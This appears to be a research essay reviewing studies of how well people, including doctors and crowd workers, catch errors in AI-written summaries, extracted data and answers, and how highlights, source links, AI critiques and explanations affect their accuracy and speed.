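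The benefit also depends on how the two verdicts are combined. Screeners keep a paper if either of them wants it, whereas developers usually combine raters' labels by majority vote. If three of the hurried raters from the earlier illustration each have a 12.6% chance of noticing an error, there is a 33% chance that at least one notices it, but only a 4% chance that two or more do. A majority vote would therefore discard most of the errors the group found.

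Keeping everything that anyone flags increases false positives. In Gartlehner's trial, single reviewers wrongly kept 21% of the irrelevant abstracts, and pairs kept 31%. This is acceptable in screening because someone then reads the papers that were kept in full. Raters' flags would need a similar follow-up by someone with enough time to check the source.

Single screening takes about 60% less time than double screening, but its results vary widely. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (2019) covers 23 single screenings by nine reviewers. The median share of studies missed was 5%, with a range of 0% to 58%, according to *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*. That paper also cites one evaluation in which single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six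 cases, and another in which it changed none. Cochrane, an international organization that publishes systematic reviews, prefers two people for the first screening but accepts one, according to *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*. It requires two for the final decision about a paper.

Crowds can screen records for eligible studies fairly well after very little training. Volunteers for *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* (2026) practiced on only five records, then screened 10,198 and found 109 of the 123 studies that the research team considered eligible. The team attributed the 14 misses partly to the short training.

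### Extracting data from papers

Extracting data from a paper is closer to checking a grounded answer, because each entry should match something in the paper, such as the number of patients who had a stroke. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* (2026) cites typical error rates of 15% to more than 40% for one person extracting data alone. *Methodological Standards for Conducting High-Quality Systematic Reviews* cites evidence that one person makes 21% more errors than two working independently, though the two take nearly twice as long in total.

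Some of these errors are disagreements about definitions, as in the legal reviews. *Core open science practices* audited labels for whether a paper shared its data and corrected about a third of them, mostly because people had understood "data sharing" differently. A second extractor will expose such a disagreement, but someone still has to decide on the definition.

Experience doesn't seem to reduce extraction errors much. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* summarizes earlier research that found similar error rates among experienced and inexperienced extractors. Wherever researchers had checked, the errors made no statistically significant difference to a review's main results. This is reassuring for systematic reviews, which average over many studies, but averaging doesn't help someone relying on a single figure.

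Reviewers have recently begun to let a language model fill in the table and then check its entries themselves. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with ordinary human extraction in six ongoing reviews, using versions of Claude from 2023 and 2024. The reviews contained 63 studies and 9,341 pieces of data. The checked AI entries were wrong 9.0% of the time and the human ones 11.0%, with major errors in 2.5% and 2.7% respectively. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

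About 99% of the data that people recorded was correct with both methods, but they missed 11% of what they should have recorded when they used AI and 13% when they didn't. Omissions were the most common error, as one would expect if a checker mainly looks at what is already in the table. An empty cell can mean that the paper doesn't report a figure or that nobody found it, and the checker has to search the paper to find out which.

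These figures describe the finished tables, so they don't show how many of the model's mistakes the checkers caught. A good model with a careless checker could produce the same result as a worse model with a careful one. People also produced the answer key, which *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, an earlier version of the paper, describes as "enhanced human data extraction". The two methods disagreed on 22.8% of the data, more than their combined error rates, so some entries differed without either being counted as wrong.

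Smaller studies also found time savings. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (2025), experts extracting data from published trials were right 85% of the time with a model's help and 80% without it. By their own timing, they took 83 seconds per task with help and 114 without. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 research coordinators extracted information from clinical trial protocols. Their median time was 90 minutes when they started with a spreadsheet that AI had filled in and about 150 minutes when they started with a blank one.

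A harder test is whether one person checking a model can match two people working separately. Peng, Fan and colleagues (2025) described a plan for a randomized trial of this in *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction*. They chose ten studies from a database of known extraction errors and planned to publish the results in 2026.

### Errors a doctor could notice without the record

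Developers who can't get raters to read a whole source often hire experts, hoping their knowledge will make up for it. Biro and colleagues tested a favorable case in a 2025 simulation, summarized in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

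Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%), and the average doctor missed two-thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least 20% must have edited each draft without correcting its error. A company that treated edits as proof of careful checking would have counted those doctors as careful.

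Reading load can't explain much of this, because the messages were short and a doctor should recognize the symptoms of ketoacidosis without opening the patient's record. Only five doctors flagged that error. Afterward, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If that is right, the problem will get worse as models make fewer errors.

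The simulation shows that expert raters can overlook errors they have the knowledge to catch. However, twenty doctors and four errors are too few for precise estimates, and the doctors knew no real patient would receive the replies. They all worked from drafts, so the simulation doesn't show how many would have missed the same danger signs when writing a reply from scratch.

### Errors that only the record reveals

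Other errors are impossible to catch from medical knowledge alone. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 77-year-old man in intensive care with an infected bile duct. An AI summary stated that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. That is a common reason, so a doctor reading only the summary would have no cause to doubt it. But the nurses' notes record that he was given the tube for a procedure.

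Chung and colleagues also mention a claim that an ultrasound scan of a patient's heart had shown no infection around the eyes. Any doctor would spot this error, since a heart scan can't show the eyes. Expertise helps raters catch such errors, but capable models may make fewer of them than plausible errors like the one about the breathing tube.

To find out how well clinicians check such claims with the record in front of them, Chung and colleagues took 100 patients from a public collection of intensive care records. Each patient had two summaries of their hospital stay, one by the doctor who treated them and one by a language model. The researchers split the summaries into 13,290 statements, some of them whole sentences and others single claims. Three clinicians, from a group of 25, labeled each statement:

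- *Supported* if the record fully backed it.
- *Not Supported* if the record contradicted it or backed only part of it.
- *Not Addressed* if the record didn't mention it.

The clinicians had a searchable PDF of all the patient's available notes except the final discharge summary. They didn't know whether a statement came from a doctor or a model. The work took 1,618 hours in total, or about 146 seconds per judgment and 5.4 hours per patient for each clinician. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators took half as long per conversational answer, but they already had the right passage on screen.

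| Statements | Agreement on all statements | Agreement where anyone chose *Not Supported* |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims, AI summaries | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| Sentences, AI summaries | 84.7% | 31.4% |
| Single claims, doctors' summaries | 73.3% | 33.2% |
| Sentences, doctors' summaries | 66.6% | 32.1% |

The figures in the last column are low partly because of how agreement is calculated. When three people split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, which counts as 33%. A figure near 33% means that nearly all these statements had split votes. Chung and colleagues also report that all three clinicians gave different labels to 478 statements. Together these numbers imply that all three clinicians chose *Not Supported* for only about 6% of the 3,402 statements that anyone marked that way.

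The high agreement in the first row comes mostly from statements that were plainly in the record. On statements that at least one clinician doubted, which a faithfulness check is meant to find, chance-corrected agreement was between 0.00 and 0.09. Sometimes the clinicians disagreed only about which negative label to use, because a statement with a little support is hard to distinguish from one with none. Other disagreements may have been due to false alarms.

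But a lone *Not Supported* label could also come from the only clinician who found the decisive note. Chung and colleagues used the majority's label as the correct answer and added physicians only when all three labels differed. Two clinicians who missed the note about the breathing tube would have outvoted one who found it. Under the rule that systematic reviewers use for abstracts, that one label would have been enough for the statement to be checked again.

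Chung and colleagues built VeriFact, a system that retrieves relevant facts from a patient's record and has a language model check the text against them. For sentences in AI summaries, VeriFact matched the clinicians' majority label 92.7% of the time, while clinicians matched each other 84.7% of the time. Chung and colleagues suggest that the system checks facts better than the average clinician.

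That comparison is unfair to the clinicians, because it is easier to match a majority than another individual. If all the disagreements were two-to-one splits, clinicians who matched each other 84.7% of the time would have matched the majority about 92% of the time. For single claims, the same calculation gives 94% for the clinicians, compared with 88.8% for the software. The clinicians' figures are somewhat inflated because each clinician's own vote counts toward the majority, so the software and the clinicians were probably close on sentences.

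### Rating whole summaries of several notes

Spending hours checking every statement isn't practical for routine use, so researchers at the University of Wisconsin and their colleagues developed a questionnaire called PDSQI-9, described in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025). It asks a doctor to score nine qualities of an AI summary, including whether it is accurate, thorough, succinct and properly cited. Seven physicians used it for 779 ratings of summaries by GPT-4o and two smaller models.

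The physicians could read all the notes the model had summarized, which came from three to five earlier visits and had a median length of 2,971 words. This is a small part of many patients' records. The paper cites a finding that one in five patients arrives at the hospital with a chart about as long as *Moby Dick* (206,000 words), which would take more than 14 hours to read.

Even with these short extracts, the physicians probably didn't read every word. The notes and a typical summary come to about 3,300 words, which would take 14 minutes to read at average speed. The median rating took 10.9 minutes for junior physicians and 9.8 for senior ones, including the time to answer the questions. This isn't necessarily a fault, because medical notes contain a lot of repeated and standard text that an experienced reader can safely skip.

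The paper reports an intraclass correlation of 0.867, which indicates high reliability, but an alpha of only 0.575. The figures differ because the first describes the average of five raters' scores, while the second describes how well individual raters agree. The earlier formula for averages, adapted to five raters, converts an alpha of 0.575 into a reliability of 0.87. A hospital that has one doctor rate each summary can therefore expect the lower figure.

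Raters agreed most on citations (alpha 0.77) and succinctness (0.66), which are easy to see in the summary. They agreed less on thoroughness (0.42) and accuracy (0.39), which can't be judged without the notes. But alpha was only 0.15 for comprehensibility, which doesn't require the notes, so the need to read them doesn't fully explain the differences. Most summaries scored near the top for both accuracy and comprehensibility, and alpha tends to be low when scores vary so little.

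The high accuracy scores are surprising because the researchers, who wanted summaries of varying quality, told the models to make deliberate mistakes such as inventions and omissions. The two smaller models, which wrote half the summaries, received only instructions of this kind. The median accuracy score was still 5 out of 5. The models may have ignored some of the instructions, or the mistakes may have affected qualities other than accuracy. The scores did separate the best summaries from the worst overall, but they don't show how many of the deliberate errors the physicians noticed.

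The study also offers a rare hint about how reading load affects raters. Physicians disagreed more about whether a summary was thorough when the notes were longer (a correlation of 0.26 with note length), and they gave lower thoroughness scores (−0.31). Some of the disagreement could come from worse summaries rather than less complete reading, because longer notes are harder for both the model and the rater.

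Physicians with at least ten years of experience and those with one to five years showed no detectable difference in their ratings of 48 summaries. Both groups had the notes, so the comparison doesn't show whether the senior physicians would have judged the summaries better than their junior colleagues without them.

### AI text compared with doctors' writing

Clinicians have also compared AI writing with other doctors' writing, especially in replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, which raters often judged as good as the doctors' replies or better. The drafts were generally longer, so length bias may have raised their ratings. In trials with real patients, though, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them.

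*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment in which 49 health professionals judged replies to 20 patient messages. Half the replies were written by an early version of ChatGPT's model and half by doctors. The raters scored the AI replies higher for empathy and readability, but their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly. A rater who has only a message and a reply can tell whether the advice is medically sound in general, but needs the patient's record to tell whether it suits someone who takes a blood thinner or had surgery last month.

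Clinicians who answer real messages have the patient's record, which may be why they edit AI drafts so much. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that AI drafts often missed clinical context in a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations.

Giving raters the record can make comparisons between summaries unfair in a different way. In Chung and colleagues' study, the doctors who wrote the human summaries had talked to the patients and seen notes from other parts of the hospital, but the clinicians checking the summaries had a file of mainly intensive care notes and scan reports. Many of the doctors' true statements therefore had no support in the file. The language model had written its summaries from notes in the same file, so almost everything it got right could be confirmed. A rater asked which summary was more faithful to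 the file would tend to choose the model's, even if the doctor's described what happened to the patient more fully and accurately.

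## Trials of highlighting and passage retrieval

The clinicians who checked statements for VeriFact needed about twice as long per judgment as annotators who already had the right passage on screen. Finding the passage therefore seems to be a large part of the work. Software can help by highlighting the sentences in a source that seem relevant to a claim, or by showing the rater only a few paragraphs. Researchers have mostly tested such tools on short texts, and the results depend heavily on whether the answer being judged is right or wrong.

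### How software matches a claim to its source

The simplest method looks for shared words. BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, scores each passage of the source against the claim:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{w} \text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f_w\,(k+1)}{f_w + k\,(1-b+b\,L/\bar{L})}$$

The sum covers the words in the claim. *f_w* is the number of times the word *w* appears in the passage, and IDF is a weight that is larger for rarer words. *L* is the length of the passage and *L̄* is the average passage length, which are included so that long passages don't score higher just by containing more words. The settings *k* and *b* control how much repetition and length affect the score.

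In the shipbuilding example, "steel" is rare in the audit, so BM25 would find the fixed-price contract as easily as a keyword search would. But for a claim about late design changes, BM25 could miss the decisive paragraph if the auditors wrote that the navy kept redrawing its plans.

Trained matchers learn from pairs of phrases with the same meaning, so that they can match passages that are worded differently. *Summary-Source Proposition-level Alignment* (2020) introduced one called SuperPAL. It correctly matched a statement about the SPLC's success in suing hate groups to a sentence about the Southern Poverty Law Center's legal victories over the Ku Klux Klan, although the two have few words in common.

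Krishna and colleagues compared eight matchers on 125 claims from human-written summaries of SQuALITY stories, which average 5,194 words. They first marked the story sentences that best supported each claim. Recall at 3 is how often a matcher put the right sentence among its top three suggestions.

| Matcher | Recall at 3 | Recall at 5 | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 38% | 46% | 56% |
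| MultiVerS (a trained fact checker) | 47% | 58% | 71% |
| SuperPAL | 61% | 68% | 77% |

Even the best matcher missed the right sentence for 39% of claims when it could suggest only three sentences. Recall also doesn't measure how a tool handles unsupported claims, because those claims have no right sentence to find. A tool with perfect recall could still highlight three irrelevant sentences for every invented claim.

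### Highlights in long stories

To test whether highlights help raters catch errors, Krishna and colleagues altered 50 claims in human-written SQuALITY summaries by changing a name or adding a negation. They adjusted the surrounding text so that no summary contradicted itself. Raters judged these claims and 50 unaltered ones with no highlights, with up to five sentences highlighted by SuperPAL, or with perfect highlights that the researchers had chosen by hand.

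| | No highlights | SuperPAL highlights | Perfect highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Median seconds per claim | 41.4 | 48.2 | 40.4 |
| Median seconds, first five claims | 115.6 | 84.6 | 60.4 |

Raters were already so accurate without highlights that there was little room for improvement. But perfect highlights saved almost no time overall either, so poor matching can't be the whole explanation. They saved about 55 seconds per claim on the first five claims, and then the advantage disappeared. Krishna and colleagues think raters got to know the story as they worked and no longer needed help finding things. If so, highlights should help most when a rater checks only one or two claims per source.

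Highlighting should have worked well on the altered claims. When someone changes a name in a true claim, the story still contains a sentence that contradicts the new version, and a highlight can lead the rater to it. Errors by language models are often harder to refute. Of five raters questioned after using highlights on real model summaries, four said the highlights were useful only sometimes. One said that for poor summaries they were "often a mess". The highlighted sentences sometimes left out a character's name, or mixed up similar objects when the source used pronouns. Numbers and abbreviations in the biomedical articles also caused problems.

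Most of these raters also used keyword search, which worked well for names but poorly for emotions and words with many synonyms. They needed search most when a claim was wrong, because they had to look beyond the highlights before they could confidently reject the claim. One rater had tried skimming and decided it was easier to read the whole document first. Krishna and colleagues recommend telling raters to read the whole document first and not to rely on highlights alone.

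### Passages, full articles and AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three kinds of help for checking answers. They recruited 162 people through Prolific and asked each to check 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three popular articles about threatened animals. The articles came from *The Conversation*, where pieces are usually about 1,000 words long. The answers covered where each study took place, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

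The model's real answers had all been correct, so the researchers had it write plausible false ones, which made up about 30% of the answers. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the false answer gave the location as Alberta instead of Scotland.

One group had the full article as a searchable PDF. A second group saw only the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest, and the third saw only an AI-written explanation of the answer. The first three rows of the table are published results, and the last two are calculated from them.

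| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (derived) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (derived) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The derivation uses the fact that accuracy and acceptance both include the right answers that people accepted. Accuracy adds the wrong answers they rejected, while acceptance adds the wrong answers they let through. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong answers. If *q* is the share of answers that are right, *a* is accuracy, *A* is the acceptance rate and *d* is the error detection rate, then

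$$d = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-A}{2(1-q)}$$

For the full article, this gives 0.5 + 0.142/0.6, or 74%. The result is approximate because 70% was only the average share of right answers. Irons and colleagues confirmed the main difference when they analyzed the wrong answers, finding that people with AI explanations caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups. The gap between passages and the full article is smaller and less certain.

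Overall accuracy barely reflects this. The three accuracy figures did not differ significantly (p = 0.08), because most answers were right, so people who accepted nearly everything were usually correct. A developer who looked only at accuracy and speed might choose the explanations, even though people using them missed more than half the errors.

The explanations may have done so badly because of how the researchers produced them. They prompted the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. For some wrong answers, the model explained why the answer was wrong instead of justifying it. The 41% may therefore mostly reflect how often the explanation pointed out the error. An AI asked to look for errors would probably have helped more.

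The passages seem to have made people more suspicious as well as faster. According to the derived figures, the passage group caught slightly more errors than the PDF group but also rejected more of the correct answers (16%, compared with 9%). This could be worthwhile if someone reviews the rejected answers afterward, as in abstract screening.

For simple answers (the location and the technology), the kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For complex answers (lists and summaries), people given the full article as a PDF were the most accurate. They were significantly more accurate than people given explanations, but their lead over people given passages was just short of significant (p = 0.08). The passage group also accepted fewer complex answers than the PDF group. Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected answers when the three paragraphs they saw didn't contain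 enough to confirm them. This analysis was exploratory, but most claims in a summary or research report resemble the complex answers more than the simple ones.

An earlier study, *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (Butcher, Zilka and colleagues, 2023), shows a similar trade-off. People who validated text extracted by software were about as precise as people who worked manually, and took a fraction of the time. Irons and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people who rely on excerpts also miss more key information.

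Irons and colleagues did not test the passages or explanations on answers that the article didn't address. They used only topics that all three articles covered, so every false answer had a true one that contradicted it. They also excluded responses from people who seemed not to have used the evidence, so the results apply to people who look at evidence and don't show how many would. Many people do look when evidence is close at hand. In a fact-checking trial described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim.

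### Highlights on right and wrong answers

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) found that highlights that speed up checking can make people worse at catching errors. HoT stands for Highlighted Chain of Thought, a method in which a language model marks the key facts in a question and then marks where its reasoning uses them. In the study, 63 students judged a model's answers to short arithmetic and reading problems, with at most two minutes for each. Some saw the answers with colored highlights, and others saw the same text without them. Highlights cut the average time from 62 seconds to 47.

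In *PageGuide*, Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that highlights evidence on the web page itself. Each of 92 students did eight tasks, half with the highlights turned on. In some tasks they checked an answer against a long, crowded page such as a transit timetable. In others they checked whether an AI agent had completed a series of steps correctly, such as finding a product and adding it to a shopping cart.

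| Trial | Answers | Judged correctly without highlights | Judged correctly with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HoT* | Right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| *HoT* | Wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| *PageGuide* | Right | 71% | 86% |
| *PageGuide* | Wrong | 60% | 70% |

In the HoT trial, the 17-point loss on wrong answers is probably real. If the two groups were about equal in size, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance, given the published spread of scores. The gain of under six points on right answers could easily be due to chance.

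If both figures are accurate, highlights would raise overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 25% of answers were wrong. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, people without highlights would reject 191 right answers and miss 28 errors, while people with highlights would reject 140 right answers and miss 45 errors. The researchers similarly argue that highlights would help in practice because models are usually right. That may be true for someone who wants to use the answers, but a rater hired to find errors would miss 60% more of them with highlights.

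PageGuide's highlights helped with wrong answers too, possibly because they take the reader to the original source. If an answer gives the wrong closing time for a recreation center and the link leads to the timetable, the reader can see the correct time. HoT's highlights show which facts the model used, but not whether it reasoned about them correctly, and bright colors may make faulty reasoning look careful. The tasks and participants also differed, so the two trials can't establish the reason.

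PageGuide saved no time on wrong answers, which took 76 seconds without highlights and 77 with them. On right answers, the time fell from 82 seconds to 71. These figures need caution because the reported overall average without highlights is 73 seconds, lower than the averages for both right and wrong answers. The researchers may have calculated the averages differently.

On the long, crowded pages, students were right 53% of the time without highlights and 62% with them; guessing would give about 50%. They scrolled 6.0 times per task without highlights and 4.6 times with them, so highlights evidently reduced the searching, but most of the difficulty of judging the answers remained.

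### Linking phrases to the source

Some tools link each phrase of a summary to the source text it came from. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested this in *Traceable Text* with medical notes of about 300 words and summaries of about 150. Moving the cursor over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching part of the note. Twenty people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family advisory council, answered questions about the notes, half of them with the links.

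The researchers chose some summaries because GPT-4 had made real mistakes in them. On questions about those mistakes, people were right 12.5% of the time without links (about 5 of 40 answers) and 70% of the time with them (about 28 of 40). The average time fell from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. On accurate summaries, the score rose from 75% to 90%, though the difference could be due to chance.

This is the largest benefit in any of these trials, and it occurred with wrong summaries. The links helped because they often led to text that contradicted the summary. For example, one summary stated that a doctor had ordered extra tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure, but the linked part of the note recorded that her blood pressure was stable and her treatment would continue.

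People without links scored low even though the notes take little more than a minute to read. The questions were deliberately tricky, and people had to select every correct option out of five to score. Many probably also trusted the summary and never compared it with the note. If so, the links helped by prompting people to make the comparison as well as by making it quicker. It is unclear whether professional raters, whose task is to compare the two, would gain as much.

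Links also tend to be worst where the summary is wrong, which is where raters need them most. Medical experts reviewed 159 links and found 129 fully correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. The wrong links came mostly from mistakes in the summary, because the note contained nothing suitable to link them to. Checking one summary and its links took the experts 10 to 25 minutes, although the note and summary together take about two minutes to read.

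For *GenAudit*, another Krishna, with Wallace and colleagues (2024), built software that highlights supporting sentences, marks suspected errors in red and suggests corrections. The researchers planted errors in 96 summaries of BBC news articles and had four people check them, with three minutes for each summary. The checkers found 62.2% of the erroneous words on their own and 79.4% with the tool.

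Highlighted evidence may have contributed little to that gain. In a separate test on news summaries, the tool marked 55% of the erroneous words. Suppose it marked the same share of the planted errors, and people accepted all its marks and found 62% of the remaining errors. They would then have found 83% in total, which is slightly more than they did find. The four were also the best of 23 candidates. Articles in this collection average only about 440 words.

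*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) reports that requiring models to cite single sentences often made their citations less accurate. Developers adopted such citations because people can check a sentence more easily than a page, but the study did not measure that benefit and calls the trade-off an open question.

### Highlights of uneven quality

In all these trials, the highlights were good most of the time. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, varied their quality on purpose. Crowd workers decided whether a research abstract met a criterion, such as involving technology for social interaction, or whether an Amazon review was about a book. The abstracts were at most 4,000 characters, or roughly 600 words. One group saw no highlights. In the others, useful highlights appeared on none, a third, two-thirds or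 all of the documents.

Good highlights saved time on two of the three tasks but did not significantly improve accuracy on any. When the researchers put six long abstracts on a page instead of three, highlights cut the median decision time by 44%, from 23.4 seconds to 13.1, while median accuracy was 67% either way. Highlights also made the work look easier, and 41% of the workers who opened this longer task with highlights went on to do it, compared with 23% without them. A company could therefore want highlights even if they did not improve accuracy.

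Misleading highlights made workers' judgments much worse. On the question about social technology, workers without highlights had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.72. On documents with misleading highlights, workers scored 0.55 when two-thirds of the documents had useful highlights and 0.18 when only a third did. Workers who saw only useless highlights decided faster than those who saw a mixture. Ramírez and colleagues suspect that these workers learned to ignore the highlights. Users of a tool that is right most of the time don't learn to ignore it, so they may follow it when it is wrong.

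The researchers also tried automatic highlighters, including a question-answering model that picks out the part of a text most likely to contain the answer. It produced useful highlights on only 40% to 59% of documents, depending on the task. Even when an abstract had nothing to do with social technology, the model highlighted a passage as if it were evidence. In those cases, it would have been most useful for the tool to show that it had found nothing, because a rater may assume that a highlighted passage is relevant.

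### When there is no support to show

Supported claims are easy to check once a highlight points to the right passage. Contradicted claims can be almost as easy if the tool happens to highlight the passage that refutes them. This is probably why links helped so much with the medical notes. But when the model invents a claim, such as the confrontation over a stolen manuscript that never takes place in the novel, the source has no passage that refutes it. The tool can only show the nearest match or nothing, and neither proves that the source doesn't support the claim.

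Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *eTracer*, tested how much highlighting contradictions helps people find them. Their tool labels each source sentence as supporting a statement, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Thirty people looked for contradictions in AI answers. They found 27.9% of them with links to whole documents, 23.4% with highlights on supporting sentences only, and 51.9% when the tool also highlighted contradicting sentences.

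Highlighting only the supporting sentences may have made people feel they had seen all the relevant evidence, which Chu and colleagues call a false-completeness bias. With 30 people, the drop from 27.9% to 23.4% is too small to establish this. The improvement from showing contradictions is much clearer, but people still missed nearly half of them.

Contradictions may also have been unusually common. In the collection that the researchers built for the tool, annotators found only 94 naturally occurring pairs of contradicting sentences, so the researchers wrote more than 3,200 others. The source material was also far from long, averaging about 24 sentences per answer. A tool that detects contradictions has nothing to highlight when the source doesn't mention the claim.

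Claims without a supporting highlight will often have support in the source anyway, so a missing highlight is an unreliable warning. Suppose 90 of 100 claims have support, and the tool finds the right sentence for 68% of those, which is SuperPAL's recall at 5. The rater can quickly confirm about 61 claims. The other 39 include all 10 unsupported claims and 29 supported ones that the tool failed to match. If the rater rejects all 39, about three-quarters of the rejections will be mistakes, but accepting them all would mean accepting all 10 unsupported claims.

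The rater could instead consult the full source whenever the tool shows no support. This would save little reading, because a summary usually makes many claims. If a summary makes 20 claims, all of them supported, and the tool has the same 68% recall, the chance that it finds the right sentence for every claim is about 1 in 2,200. Even with 95% recall, the chance is only 36%. The rater would therefore have to open the source for most summaries, including faithful ones.

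## Trials of AI critiques, explanations and debate

Unlike highlighting software, a language model that has processed the whole source can report that nothing in it supports a claim. The rater then has to decide whether to believe the model. Researchers have tried three kinds of help for raters. In a critique, a model lists possible flaws in an answer. In an explanation, it argues for a verdict. In a debate, two models or two people argue for opposite answers and quote the source to a judge.

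### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a model to criticize summaries and tested whether its criticisms helped labelers find flaws. The source texts ran from 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, which take about 6 to 12 minutes to read. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In one training example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom but omitted that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

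Labelers wrote down every flaw they could find. They had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the text as they needed. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms by the model and could adopt any of them with a click. Labelers with the model's help found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They found fault with 78% of the summaries that a model had written, compared with 54% for labelers working alone, and scored those summaries lower (4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6).

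Labelers who adopted false criticisms would also appear to find more flaws. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and later had the same writers judge the labelers' criticisms. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

| | Working alone | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
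| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (derived) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Most of the extra flaws that labelers found with the model's help were real, but labelers still missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. The number of minor flaws found increased the most, with smaller increases for major and critical ones. Many of the model's criticisms were about omissions, which keyword search and highlights don't help labelers find.

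The trial doesn't show that critiques improve preference labels. Saunders and colleagues first tried having labelers compare answers, but found that task harder to work with. Labelers might reject the answer with more criticisms even if its flaws were trivial. A summary with few criticisms may also be unsound, because the researchers' tests suggested that models could detect flaws they didn't mention.

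### Explanations that argue for a verdict

Unlike a critique, an explanation gives the rater a verdict. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people recruited through Prolific judge 20 claims each, half of them false. Crowd workers had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool fact-checkers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

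Some participants saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that software had retrieved for the claim. Others saw a short explanation in which ChatGPT judged the claim true or false based on the same paragraphs. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. The table shows how often participants judged claims correctly.

| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
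| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People judged 74% of claims correctly with explanations and 73% with paragraphs, but they took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 minutes with paragraphs. As in the trial by Irons and colleagues, overall accuracy was similar, but people handled the AI's mistakes very differently. People who read a wrong explanation did worse than those who saw only the claim.

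By these figures, explanations give better overall accuracy than paragraphs if fewer than about 30% of the explanations are wrong. Current models would easily meet that standard on claims like these. But if people still followed most wrong explanations, a developer's human labels would repeat the model's mistakes.

Showing people ChatGPT's arguments both for and against a claim reduced overreliance, but people also lost much of the benefit of correct explanations. ChatGPT could invent evidence for the wrong side. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in career wins among baseball managers, the supporting explanation repeated that he ranks third, while the opposing one correctly put him fifth. A reader with no other source had to guess which was right.

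Si and colleagues conclude that adding explanations to the paragraphs brought no benefit over paragraphs alone. The table implies an overall accuracy of about 77% with both and 73% or 74% with either alone, so a small benefit is possible. Each group had only 16 people, too few to reliably detect a benefit that small.

People may follow wrong explanations because checking them is too much work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tests this idea with mazes that people solved with a simulated AI's help. When a maze was hard to solve alone, people relied less on wrong suggestions if the explanation made the suggestion easy to check, for example by marking a route, which is much quicker to follow than to find.

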